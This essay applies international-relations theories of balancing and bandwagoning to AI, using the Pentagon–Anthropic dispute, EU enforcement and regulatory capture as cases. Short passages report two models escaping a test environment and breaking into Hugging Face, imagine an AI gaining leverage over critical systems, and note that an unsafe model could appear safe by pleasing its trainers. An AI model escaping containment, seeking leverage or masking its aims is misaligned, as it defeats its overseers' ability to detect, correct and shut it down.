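# Will institutions side with powerful AI instead of checking it?

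## Balancing, bandwagoning and what it means to check an AI

When one state grows much stronger than its neighbours, they can resist it, which international relations scholars call balancing, or join it, which they call bandwagoning. Scholars have argued for decades about which is more common. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence, where the growing power, here called the leader, may be a state, a company or, possibly, an AI system itself. Those facing a leader could include a government whose tax office and army depend on models from abroad, a software company that builds its main product on a much larger developer's model, and a public that relies on a handful of chatbots for advice. Each can try to limit the leader, join it, wait for others to act, or keep its options open. *After Hedging*, a study of Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Thailand during a change in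 the international order, sorts state policy in much the same way and explains the choice by the advantages and disadvantages that policymakers perceive.

*Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) explains why it matters whether states usually balance or bandwagon. If neighbours unite against any state that grows too strong, conquest gains little, and a great power can leave distant places to look after themselves. If they tend to join the stronger side, each victory makes the next one easier. Dean Acheson assumed bandwagoning when he warned the American cabinet in 1947 that losing Greece would endanger Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of western Europe. Scholars have mostly held that states balance, while practitioners have feared (or hoped) that they bandwagon. The difference matters just as much for AI. If institutions tend to resist a dangerous concentration of power, it will provoke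 its own opposition. If they tend to join it, it will keep growing unless somebody sets out to prevent that.

### Three definitions of bandwagoning

Scholars disagree partly about what the terms mean. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, Kenneth Waltz used "bandwagoning" to mean joining the stronger coalition and "balancing" to mean joining the weaker one. Stephen Walt redefined both terms in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He thought that states react to threat, and that power is only one part of threat. He therefore used "balancing" to mean allying with others against the main threat, and "bandwagoning" to mean aligning with the source of that threat.

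Schweller objected that nobody outside the field uses "bandwagoning" to mean giving in to the most threatening neighbour, which is closer to capitulation. In ordinary use, people join a bandwagon because a candidate or movement looks likely to win, and often because they want a share of the winnings. Schweller argued that states balance to keep what they have and usually bandwagon to get something they want, so a state can bandwagon even when nobody is threatening it.

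The definition of bandwagoning matters because it determines which cases a researcher counts. Walt's evidence came from the Middle East and Southwest Asia, where every state he examined faced an external threat throughout the period. He found that balancing was common and bandwagoning rare. But a state that joined the likely winner for profit, while facing no threat, could not have appeared in such a sample. Walt did list Mussolini's declaration of war on France in 1940 as bandwagoning for a share of the spoils. Schweller objects that this example fits Walt's own definition poorly, since protection from Germany was not Italy's main reason for joining the war.

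The terms would cause the same trouble in the study of AI. Suppose a small country signs a ten-year agreement to run its public services on American models, in return for early access and a data centre. By Waltz's definition, it has bandwagoned if the American side is stronger. By Walt's, it has bandwagoned only if the United States is the state it has most reason to fear. If it fears China more, signing counts as balancing. By Schweller's, it has bandwagoned if it signed because it expected the United States to come out ahead and wanted a share of the gains. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore study the same list of contracts and disagree about whether nearly all the signatories are bandwagoning or hardly any.

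For AI, it seems best to define bandwagoning as aligning with the leader and accepting a subordinate place, whether out of fear or for gain. An outsider often cannot tell which motive a ministry has, and the same oversight is lost either way. The motive still matters for prevention, because a promise of protection will do little for an institution that joined for the money.

The definition of balancing needs less revision. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a test of which foreign policies language models recommend, describes balancing as building up one's own capabilities or joining alliances in response to a rising power, and buck-passing as leaving the burden of balancing to other actors. Buck-passing can be hard to distinguish from bandwagoning. The Soviet Union's pact with Nazi Germany could be seen as joining the threatening side to divert an attack or as leaving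 France and Britain to resist, and Schweller suspected that these are the same thing.

Hedging means keeping ties with rival leaders so as not to depend on either. In *Theorizing Hedging*, Kuik (2026) argues that states below great-power rank usually hedge under uncertainty, rather than balance or bandwagon. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *CAG Book Talk* summarises Kuik's idea as a search for insurance with three parts: active neutrality, ties with all sides, and offsetting moves that change with circumstances. Kuik also notes that farmers, fund managers and people in competitive organisations hedge in similar ways, which is some reason to think the concept also applies to companies. For example, a hospital group hedges when it pays for two AI suppliers although one would meet its needs.

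Underbalancing is failing to resist a real threat, or resisting too little, when resistance was both possible and needed. *Unanswered Threats* (Schweller 2004) applies the term to states that do not recognise the danger, states that choose not to react and states that react in "paltry and imprudent ways", and traces much of this to domestic politics. That explanation belongs to neoclassical realism, a school that Rose (1998) named and described in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*. Neoclassical realists hold that a country's relative power sets the broad limits of its foreign policy, but that politicians' perceptions and the state's ability to draw resources from its society shape what it does. Two governments of equal strength can therefore respond differently to the same threat.

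### Three kinds of leader, and what can check them

A check here means any working power to inspect, limit, correct, refuse or stop a leader. The available checks depend heavily on the kind of leader.

When one state has better AI than its rivals, no court can order it to slow down, so other states have to rely on their own strength, alliances, treaties or threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a harsh version of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centres. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position. If they are right, there is a crude check between states. It can stop a project, but it gives nobody a way to inspect one and ask for changes, and it depends on rivals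 noticing the bid in time.

A company that controls frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) is easier to check because it operates under some government's law. The mildest check is inspection. Licensing, which requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, goes further. The European Union's system falls between the two. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao 高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that the EU's AI Office can request technical documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. The Office sent its first formal requests for information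 on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

Contracts can also serve as checks, and so can refusing to sell or buy. All of these appeared in the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the department. This account comes from Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

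The courts then split. In late August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation that rested on a different legal basis (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

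Each side in this dispute can be described as both the leader and the check. The company tried to limit what a very powerful state could do with AI, and the state tried to limit its own dependence on a company that set conditions. Calling these efforts checks does not imply that they were wise or just. The case shows that a supplier can refuse the largest customer in its market, suffer for it, and still get a hearing before judges who do not answer to that customer.

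The controller of an AI system is the company or government that decides what the system is trained and used to do. Both may be involved, with a government giving the orders and a company building the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the most powerful systems will probably be developed on the orders of states that want more international influence, since states that do not put power first are likely to lose ground to those that do. If so, a perfectly obedient AI system could still do great harm, and checking only the system would not restrain the state directing it.

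A leader could also be an AI system that acts on its own, against or beyond its controller's wishes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that such a system might seek bargaining leverage by hacking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in does not make them leaders in the sense used here, because a system becomes a leader only when it holds power that its controller cannot simply take back. The obvious check is shutdown. Narrower checks come first, such as withdrawing passwords and network access or requiring a human's approval for certain actions, but all of these checks depend on someone noticing what the system is doing.

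### Telling bandwagoning from buying

A definition of bandwagoning has to distinguish submitting to a strong supplier from merely buying from one, or it would cover every office with a chatbot subscription. In a later essay that Schweller quotes, Walt gave three marks of bandwagoning: the weaker party makes concessions that the dominant one does not match, accepts a subordinate role, and, most important in Walt's view, becomes willing to support or tolerate its dominant partner's illegitimate acts.

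Unequal exchange is the easiest of these to overlook, because the weaker party may well be better off for it. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (Poulshock, 2019) shows why with a mathematical model that applies to any agent, whether a person or a group acting together. When one agent spends power to help another, the recipient gains a multiple of the amount spent, which Poulshock sets at two. Suppose two agents start with 100 units each. The first spends 10 to help the second, who gains 20. The second then spends 6 to help the first, who gains 12. The first now has 102 units and the second 114, so both have gained, but the second is 12 units ahead. In the model, each agent's ideal is to be at the hub of a network of such exchanges, with everyone else giving to it and getting less in return.

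Still, plenty of ordinary customers trade with dominant firms on such terms, so unequal exchange is weak evidence by itself. The test depends mostly on the other two marks: whether the institution has given up a power to inspect, refuse or leave, and whether it now lets pass conduct that it would otherwise have contested. Three invented cases show how the test works.

Suppose a ministry runs a tender for a chatbot to draft letters, signs a two-year contract and keeps the right to examine the system's logs. It could go back to its old templates next month. The ministry has made a purchase without subordinating itself to the supplier, even if the supplier is far richer and makes a very large profit on the deal. That could change by the third renewal if the staff who knew how to write the letters have left and no other supplier can read the files.

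Suppose that another ministry has a contractual right to an independent audit of the model it uses to assess benefit claims. The developer lets customers know that those who insist on audits will wait a year for the next version, and the ministry drops the audit. It has given up a check in return for nothing more than continued access, and it has accepted that the supplier sets the terms of supervision. Whether the third mark is present depends on what the audit would have looked for. If claimants had already complained of unlawful refusals, the ministry is bandwagoning in the full sense, because it is now tolerating conduct that it had both the duty and the means to investigate. If three other bodies run the same audit, it has made a bad deal and not much more. Schweller might call the first version capitulation, since the developer applied pressure. If the ministry had instead offered to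 drop the audit to get the next version sooner, it would have been bandwagoning for profit.

The hardest case is a regulator that borrows its inspectors from the firm it supervises and relies on it for technical advice. Nobody there has decided to side with the firm, and the staff may be honest and hard-working and see themselves as its sternest critics. Yet they measure danger with the firm's own tests and learn of problems when the firm chooses to disclose them. Economists and lawyers call the general phenomenon regulatory capture, in which special interests bend state intervention to their own ends. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it, because the technology changes fast, resources are concentrated and the firms know far more than the officials do. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies for expertise.

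Regulators can be captured without corruption, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because they find it hard not to defer to the people who understand the product. The paper, which opposes a central AI regulator, also argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that many other groups, from universities to lawyers, have reasons to push a regulator against AI. A captured agency therefore may not always favour the developer. Distance from industry also has a drawback, because some government bodies need close relations with companies to test their models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes such bodies and suggests that this collaboration is easier when other agencies do the regulating, though it also identifies benefits in keeping expertise and enforcement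 together.

The borrowed regulator is bandwagoning in its effects once it has lost any independent way of finding out that the firm is wrong. But the theory was made to explain decisions, and the regulator made no decision to side with the firm. The remedy is also different, because the regulator needs its own engineers, while the ministry that dropped its audit needed more nerve or another supplier.

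### Anarchy among states, law within them

The borrowed regulator points to the main difficulty in applying this theory to AI. Realists write about anarchy, by which they mean only that no authority stands above states. A state that faces a stronger neighbour has nobody to appeal to, so it must create any check itself, by arming or finding allies. But legislatures can regulate a company, courts can hear claims against it and its customers can sue. Even an AI system that misbehaves runs on machines that somebody owns, and the law can reach the owner. Poulshock's model is general, but Poulshock deliberately left out institutions, which are what separate the two situations.

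Checks therefore fail differently inside a state than among states. Among states, the typical failure is a coalition that never forms. Inside a state the checks mostly exist already, and institutions can lose them without anyone choosing to side with the leader, as when a post stays vacant or an agency stops asking for documents because the last batch took a year to read. The EU's new powers are a fair example of how far capacity can fall short of law, so that a check that exists on paper may not work when somebody needs it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published days before those powers took effect, put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would act as the contact point for market surveillance, a step due the previous August. And when OpenAI's models broke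 into Hugging Face, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

The contrast has limits. A government that depends on a company's models may hesitate to enforce its own laws against that company, and a firm can respond to a strict regulator by withdrawing its product from the country. The law also doesn't always favour restraint, since the Pentagon used legal powers to punish a supplier for the limits the supplier wanted. The contrast would be hardest to maintain for an AI system acting on its own. At first, the law would apply to it through its controller, and a competent operator could switch it off. But if it gained the kind of leverage that *Triple Risk* describes, for instance over a power grid, a court order to its controller would have little effect. Institutions would then deal with it roughly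 as states deal with one another.

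## Giving in to a threat

A state that cannot stop a dangerous neighbour may join it in the hope of being left alone. This is bandwagoning out of fear, and Walt's balance-of-threat theory is the best-known account of when it happens. Walt thought that states seldom do this, and mostly when they have run out of better options.

### Why threatened states usually resist

In three major coalitions of the twentieth century, states joined the side that was already stronger. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, argues that they did so because they feared the other side more. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states ally against whichever state is strongest, so it does not explain these coalitions. By Walt's figures, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. After Russia left the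 war and the United States joined it, the Allied share was 51.7%. In the Second World War, American, British and Soviet defence spending was about 4.5 times Germany's. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet western Europe sided with the Americans.

Threat has four components in this theory. Aggregate power is a state's total resources, such as its population, industry and armed forces. Proximity matters because a neighbour can usually do more harm than a distant state. Offensive capability is the ability to attack others, which even a rich state may lack. Perceived intentions are what others believe the state wants to do with its power. If two states are equally powerful, the one that seems more aggressive should provoke more resistance. Walt admitted that threat is hard to measure, but pointed out that power is too.

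Waltz had already argued for resisting, because a state on the weaker side is safer and its help is worth more, provided that the coalition can grow strong enough to deter an attack. A state that joins the threatening side has to rely on the goodwill of the power it feared. Wikisum's *Walt*, a set of student notes on *The Origins of Alliances*, adds that members of a balancing coalition make believable promises because they stay in it to protect themselves. A strong state that wants others to bandwagon must make a sacrifice to convince them that it won't turn on them later.

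The same notes list three conditions under which Walt expected more bandwagoning: the state is much weaker than the threat, it has no available allies, or a war is already under way. Each condition weakens the case for resisting. A very weak state adds little to a coalition and may be the first to fall. A state without allies would have to resist alone. Once a war's winner seems clear, further resistance brings punishment without changing the result.

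### The evidence and the problem of the 1930s

Walt's evidence of frequent balancing comes from alliances that Middle Eastern states formed between 1955 and 1979 and, in the later study, from the foreign policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan.

Iran in 1946 is the most instructive of these cases, because two of the three conditions for bandwagoning seemed to hold. Soviet troops had stayed in the north after the Second World War, and separatist governments had taken over in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, began with concessions. He signed an oil agreement with Moscow, but made it conditional on a full Soviet withdrawal and the approval of a parliament that was likely to reject it. In August he invited three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet. The Iranians repeatedly asked what support the United States would give, and the American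 ambassador answered cautiously. The Shah still ordered Qavam to remove the Tudeh ministers on 17 October, eleven days before the United States announced an arms sale.

Walt took this as evidence that even a weak state will resist without a firm promise of help. Several historians, however, think the American ambassador's private urging was decisive, which makes the evidence a little weaker. Turkey was clearer, telling Washington it would fight to keep Soviet bases off its territory even if it had to fight alone, although some American officials doubted this. After its 1962 border war with China, India accepted $92 million worth of American arms by 1965 and $130 million worth of Soviet arms by May 1964. India apparently cared more about China, the nearer enemy, than about the rivalry between its two suppliers.

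These histories show that threatened states can resist under heavy pressure. They are much weaker evidence of how often states in general resist, partly because of Schweller's objection that a sample of threatened states favours balancing. The method is also somewhat circular, because a historian often has to infer how threatening a neighbour seemed from the same speeches and alliances that the threat is supposed to explain.

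The political scientist Robert Kaufman argued that the response to Nazi Germany does not fit Walt's theory, in which states mostly balance. Britain and France let Hitler rearm, send troops into the Rhineland, annex Austria and take part of Czechoslovakia before they committed to fight. Several east European states aligned with Germany, and Walt himself counted those alignments as bandwagoning. *Testing theories of alliance formation* gives Walt's explanation in a note, which is that confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims slowed the response until events made those aims clear.

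The timing gives Walt some support. German troops entered Prague in March 1939, and Britain guaranteed Poland's independence later that month. But if every delay can be explained as uncertainty about intentions, hardly any delay could count against his theory. Even if Walt is right that states usually balance against threats, they may do it too late. By the time Hitler's aims were clear, Germany had gained territory, soldiers and the Czech arms industry.

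### What makes an AI leader threatening

Walt was writing about states with armies, so each component of threat needs an equivalent for AI. The table suggests some.

| Component | AI company | State with superior AI | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Computing power, revenue, staff and users | Its companies' AI, plus its economy and armed forces | Ability across many tasks, and the number of copies running |
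| Proximity | How much an institution's daily work depends on its products | Shared networks and suppliers, as well as borders | Access to passwords, files and machines |
| Offensive capability | Power to withdraw, reprice or alter a product | Cyberattacks, AI-guided weapons, control over exports of chips and models | Ability to break into computers or deceive people |
| Perceived intentions | Public promises and conduct in past disputes | Military doctrine and treatment of weaker states | Behaviour in tests and in ordinary use |

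Proximity changes the most. A tax office can depend completely on a company on another continent, and the dependence grows through purchases that each look sensible. Offensive capability is also harder to see than it was in 1939, because a model that finds security flaws can help repair a network or attack it, while tanks on a border have few peaceful uses.

Perceived intentions may therefore matter more than the other three components. Suppose the clerks in a tax office have used the same AI assistant for three years. The company behind it has grown enormously, its software runs in every department, and it could halt the office's work by cutting off access. The threat is high on the first three components. But the assistant is polite and useful, and the company answers complaints within a day, so hardly anyone in the office would call it a threat. Under Walt's theory, we would expect the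 office to do little to protect itself until the company or its software does visible harm. An event like the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might change people's minds.

The office isn't necessarily making a mistake. Western Europe also declined to balance against the more powerful United States, and most western Europeans would say this worked out well. The danger is that a company's intentions can change much faster than an institution can reduce its dependence on it. A company can get a new owner in a month, while retraining staff and moving records to another supplier could take years.

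Judging the intentions of an AI system is harder still. A government can study another state's military plans or follow its internal disputes. Most of the evidence about an AI system's intentions is its behaviour, and developers train it to behave in ways that people like. One would expect pleasant behaviour from a safe system, but also from an unsafe one that had learned what its trainers rewarded. Institutions may therefore see no threat for a long time, even if there is one.

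### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In the 2026 dispute over military uses of Claude, the leader was a state. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, explicitly threatened one of its own suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which both sides accept.

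American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department had always contained the two limits in dispute, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the department did with the model. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

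On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

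Anthropic's chief executive refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI systems were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, which can combine purchased records of people's movements and web browsing into a picture of anyone's life. He noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential. He said Anthropic would help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

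The penalty came the next day, when President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the department and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Officials did not complete the formal determination until 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

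### What the rival developers did

OpenAI had meanwhile announced its own agreement on 28 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. On 2 March the company added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data.

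Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's account of its surveillance protections "misleading at best". Still, OpenAI did keep a check that Anthropic had lacked. It says it runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and that its engineers can verify how the Pentagon uses it. Whether this works depends on what the engineers are allowed to see and whether OpenAI would really cancel the contract, and outsiders can't easily find out either of these things.

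Other firms followed on 1 May, when the department announced agreements to put the technology of seven companies on its classified networks. The seven were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and the department added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The terms allow "any lawful use", according to Curry's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (2026). In July the Office of Senator Warren complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about any contractual limits.

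### The courts and the question of intentions

Anthropic brought both of its lawsuits on 9 March. The California judge suspended the measures on 26 March, five months before striking them down. The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the designation under a 2018 procurement security law, refused on 8 April to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the supply of AI during an active military conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After the same court ruled against Anthropic in September, the company asked the full court to rehear the case. That request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would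 probably grant it.

The two courts disagreed about whether the department faced a real threat. Before the dispute, the department had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026. The company's size, its products and their place in military systems had hardly changed since then, but in his memorandum Michael described its attitude in the press as increasingly hostile and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

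The California judge did not believe that this fear was genuine. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government had also kept discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. The judge concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. But the majority in Washington held that the department "had ample support" for finding a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An outsider trying to apply Walt's theory would first have to decide whether a change in perceived intentions turned a trusted supplier into a threat within weeks, as the majority's view implies, or whether the department claimed a threat in order to punish a company for speaking out, as the California judge's view implies.

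### Who resisted and who complied

Anthropic met Walt's first condition for giving in, since it was far weaker than the government threatening it. Anthropic expected the full penalty to cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The second condition held only in part. The company had no coalition of rival developers beside it, but it could go to court, which a threatened state cannot. Its supporters there included retired military officers, civil-liberties groups, four technology trade associations, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Most of this help came only after Anthropic had refused, much as American arms reached Iran only after the Shah had acted. The third condition did not hold, because the outcome was still uncertain and Anthropic had other customers.

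Walt's conditions don't include an institution's sense of its own purpose, which probably mattered here. Anthropic told the court that dropping the two limits would undermine the company's purpose. An institution has less to gain from making a concession to stay safe if it believes the concession would end its reason for existing.

Federal agencies complied at once. The personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". But these agencies answer to the president, so their compliance is very weak evidence of bandwagoning.

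Private customers are better evidence for the theory. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with what it described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. All three of Walt's conditions roughly held, since these firms were weak compared with the government, few could count on anyone to protect them, and the penalty was already in force. The first ruling in Anthropic's favour made the outcome uncertain again, but the pressure on contractors continued. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

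It is less clear that giving in would have protected Anthropic itself. In court the government argued that the company might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. The judge took this as conceding that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have prevented the penalty. Michael's friendly email suggests that giving in might have worked, and the judge thought it plausible that officials would have made a quiet deal once they had punished the company in public. A firm deciding whether to submit could not have known which to expect, and this uncertainty about whether the stronger side will keep its promises is what makes bandwagoning out of fear so risky.

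Fear explains the rival developers' behavior least well. They were large companies with other customers, and Hegseth had presented them as the suppliers who caused no trouble. Some may have worried about becoming the next target, since the trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. OpenAI also opposed the designation and asked the department to offer its terms to every developer. But these companies were being offered a place on classified networks just as a leading competitor was losing its own, and they would have had reason to accept even without any threat.

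## Joining for gain

The developers that accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026 stood to gain from doing so, and Schweller thought that gain explains most bandwagoning. Walt could hardly have found this, because he studied only threatened states. Schweller borrows a comparison with a burning house. Almost everyone runs out of one, so a researcher who watched only burning houses would learn little about why people leave home at other times.

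Schweller also expected bandwagoning to be common because it is easier than balancing. A state that balances has to pay for an army and may have to fight, while a state that joins the winning side can often leave the fighting to others. States that join for rewards also make better partners than states that are forced to join, which tend to desert at the first chance. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France made offers to nearly every power that had opposed him. Charles II of England got subsidies of £225,000 a year and the promise of land around the Scheldt estuary.

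### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller calls his theory balance of interests. He defines a state's interest as x − y, where x is how much the state will sacrifice to gain more and y is how much it will sacrifice to defend what it has. The result is negative for a satisfied state and positive for a revisionist state, which wants to change the existing order. Schweller names four kinds of state after animals.

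| Kind | What it will pay for | Usual behaviour | Historical example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | A lot to defend, little to gain | Balancing, or buck-passing if others will act | Britain against Louis XIV and Napoleon | The US government, protecting its lead in AI |
| Lamb | Little for either | Appeasing, following a trend or keeping its distance | Czechoslovakia in the 1930s | A contractor that drops Claude to avoid trouble with the Pentagon |
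| Jackal | A lot to defend, and even more to gain | Following a stronger power for a share | Italy under Mussolini | A cloud company that buys into an AI developer |
| Wolf | Almost anything to gain | Reckless expansion | Germany under Hitler | A state or company that stakes its survival on building the most powerful AI first |

The counterparts are only approximate. The United States has a lot to protect. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts its share of the world's AI computing performance at about 75% in May 2025, against 15% for China. But a government with that lead may also want a much bigger one, which would make it less like a lion.

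The formula also gives the same score, −1, to a state with x = 1 and y = 2 and a state with x = 9 and y = 10, although the first would hardly fight for anything and the second would fight for almost everything. Schweller also has to judge x and y largely from what states did, so it is easy to assign a state its animal after the fact. He lists France among the lambs that bandwagoned with Hitler in the 1930s, yet France declared war on Germany in September 1939.

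### Four kinds of bandwagoning

In jackal bandwagoning, a state sides with an expanding power to get a share of what that power takes. The two often agree on how to divide the gains. Germany and Italy gave Hungary a strip of Slovakia after the Munich agreement of 1938, and Hitler gave it the rest of Ruthenia the following March. Hungary joined Germany's Anti-Comintern Pact and left the League of Nations. Microsoft's long partnership with OpenAI has a similar structure, though it involves no conquest. Microsoft supplied money and computing power, and for years had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology.

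Piling on means joining the winning side when the outcome is already clear. The Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in 1945 to get a share in the occupation. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan in February 1945 because the Allies were going to exclude latecomers from the conference that founded the United Nations. A possible AI example is the $26 billion private sale of shares that accompanied Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. The buyers included Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and several other chip companies (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Investors already valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so the buyers were hardly backing an outsider. The example is imperfect, though, because they paid full price and the contest among developers isn't over.

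Some states join a side because they think it is the wave of the future. Germany's victories in May 1940 persuaded Japan to abandon neutrality, and "Don't miss the bus" became a Japanese catchphrase. Businesses may be adopting AI agents for the same reason. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how demand for Claude Code and Cowork surprised even Anthropic in 2026. Many customers surely bought these tools because they were useful, and sales figures can't separate that motive from the fear of missing out.

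Schweller's last kind is contagion, also called the domino effect, in which one country's change of course sets off others nearby. In his hopeful example, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization reached an accord in 1993, and Jordan, Syria and Lebanon were then each reportedly looking for a similar arrangement. Jordan signed a treaty the next year, but the other two did not. In AI, a deal between one cloud company and one developer may push their rivals into deals of their own. OpenAI's agreement with Amazon in February 2026 came two months before Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, although tension over those rights began before the Amazon agreement.

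These examples show that states sometimes join for gain, but not how often, because Schweller collected cases of joining and did not count the states that turned down similar offers. He also thought that bandwagoning can do good, such as when states join a coalition defending a stable order. Similarly, if many customers chose a developer because it accepted independent audits, they would strengthen a check.

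### How much alignment money buys

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt had already tested whether states choose their allies to get aid. He concluded that neither aid nor political penetration is a powerful cause of alignment by itself, and that both rarely give the donor much leverage. India fits this well, since it took arms from both superpowers in the 1960s without joining either.

Walt's finding on aid answers only part of Schweller's argument. Walt studied the effect of aid on the same threatened states, and a loan matters little to a government worried about survival. Aid is also a smaller prize than half of a neighbour's territory. But the finding counts against the idea that a rich leader can cheaply buy allies who have other reasons to stay away.

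Meyer and Wesseler (2025), in *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks*, estimated the effect of aid more exactly for the Cold War, by comparing American and Soviet loans and grants with countries' votes in the UN General Assembly. Because a donor may reward countries that were already moving its way, a simple comparison would mislead. They therefore used changes in aid to the rest of a country's region, which mostly reflected politics in Washington and Moscow. Doubling American aid moved a neutral country about 1% of the distance to the average NATO member. If each further doubling had the same effect, moving the country a tenth of the way would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much aid.

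Aid did increase countries' alignment with the superpowers, but only very slightly. Meyer and Wesseler still think it was worth the cost, because the superpowers seem to have valued alignment so highly that the benefits to the United States were about five times the cost. Countries can also trade UN votes for aid more easily than they can trade a military alliance, so the effect on alliances could be even smaller.

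Their study also found that countries got the largest payments where the two superpowers had similar economic power over them, and little where one dominated, as the United States did in Latin America. If the same holds among AI developers, partners will get good terms while several developers compete for them, but once one developer is far ahead, it can offer less and still find partners.

### The promise problem

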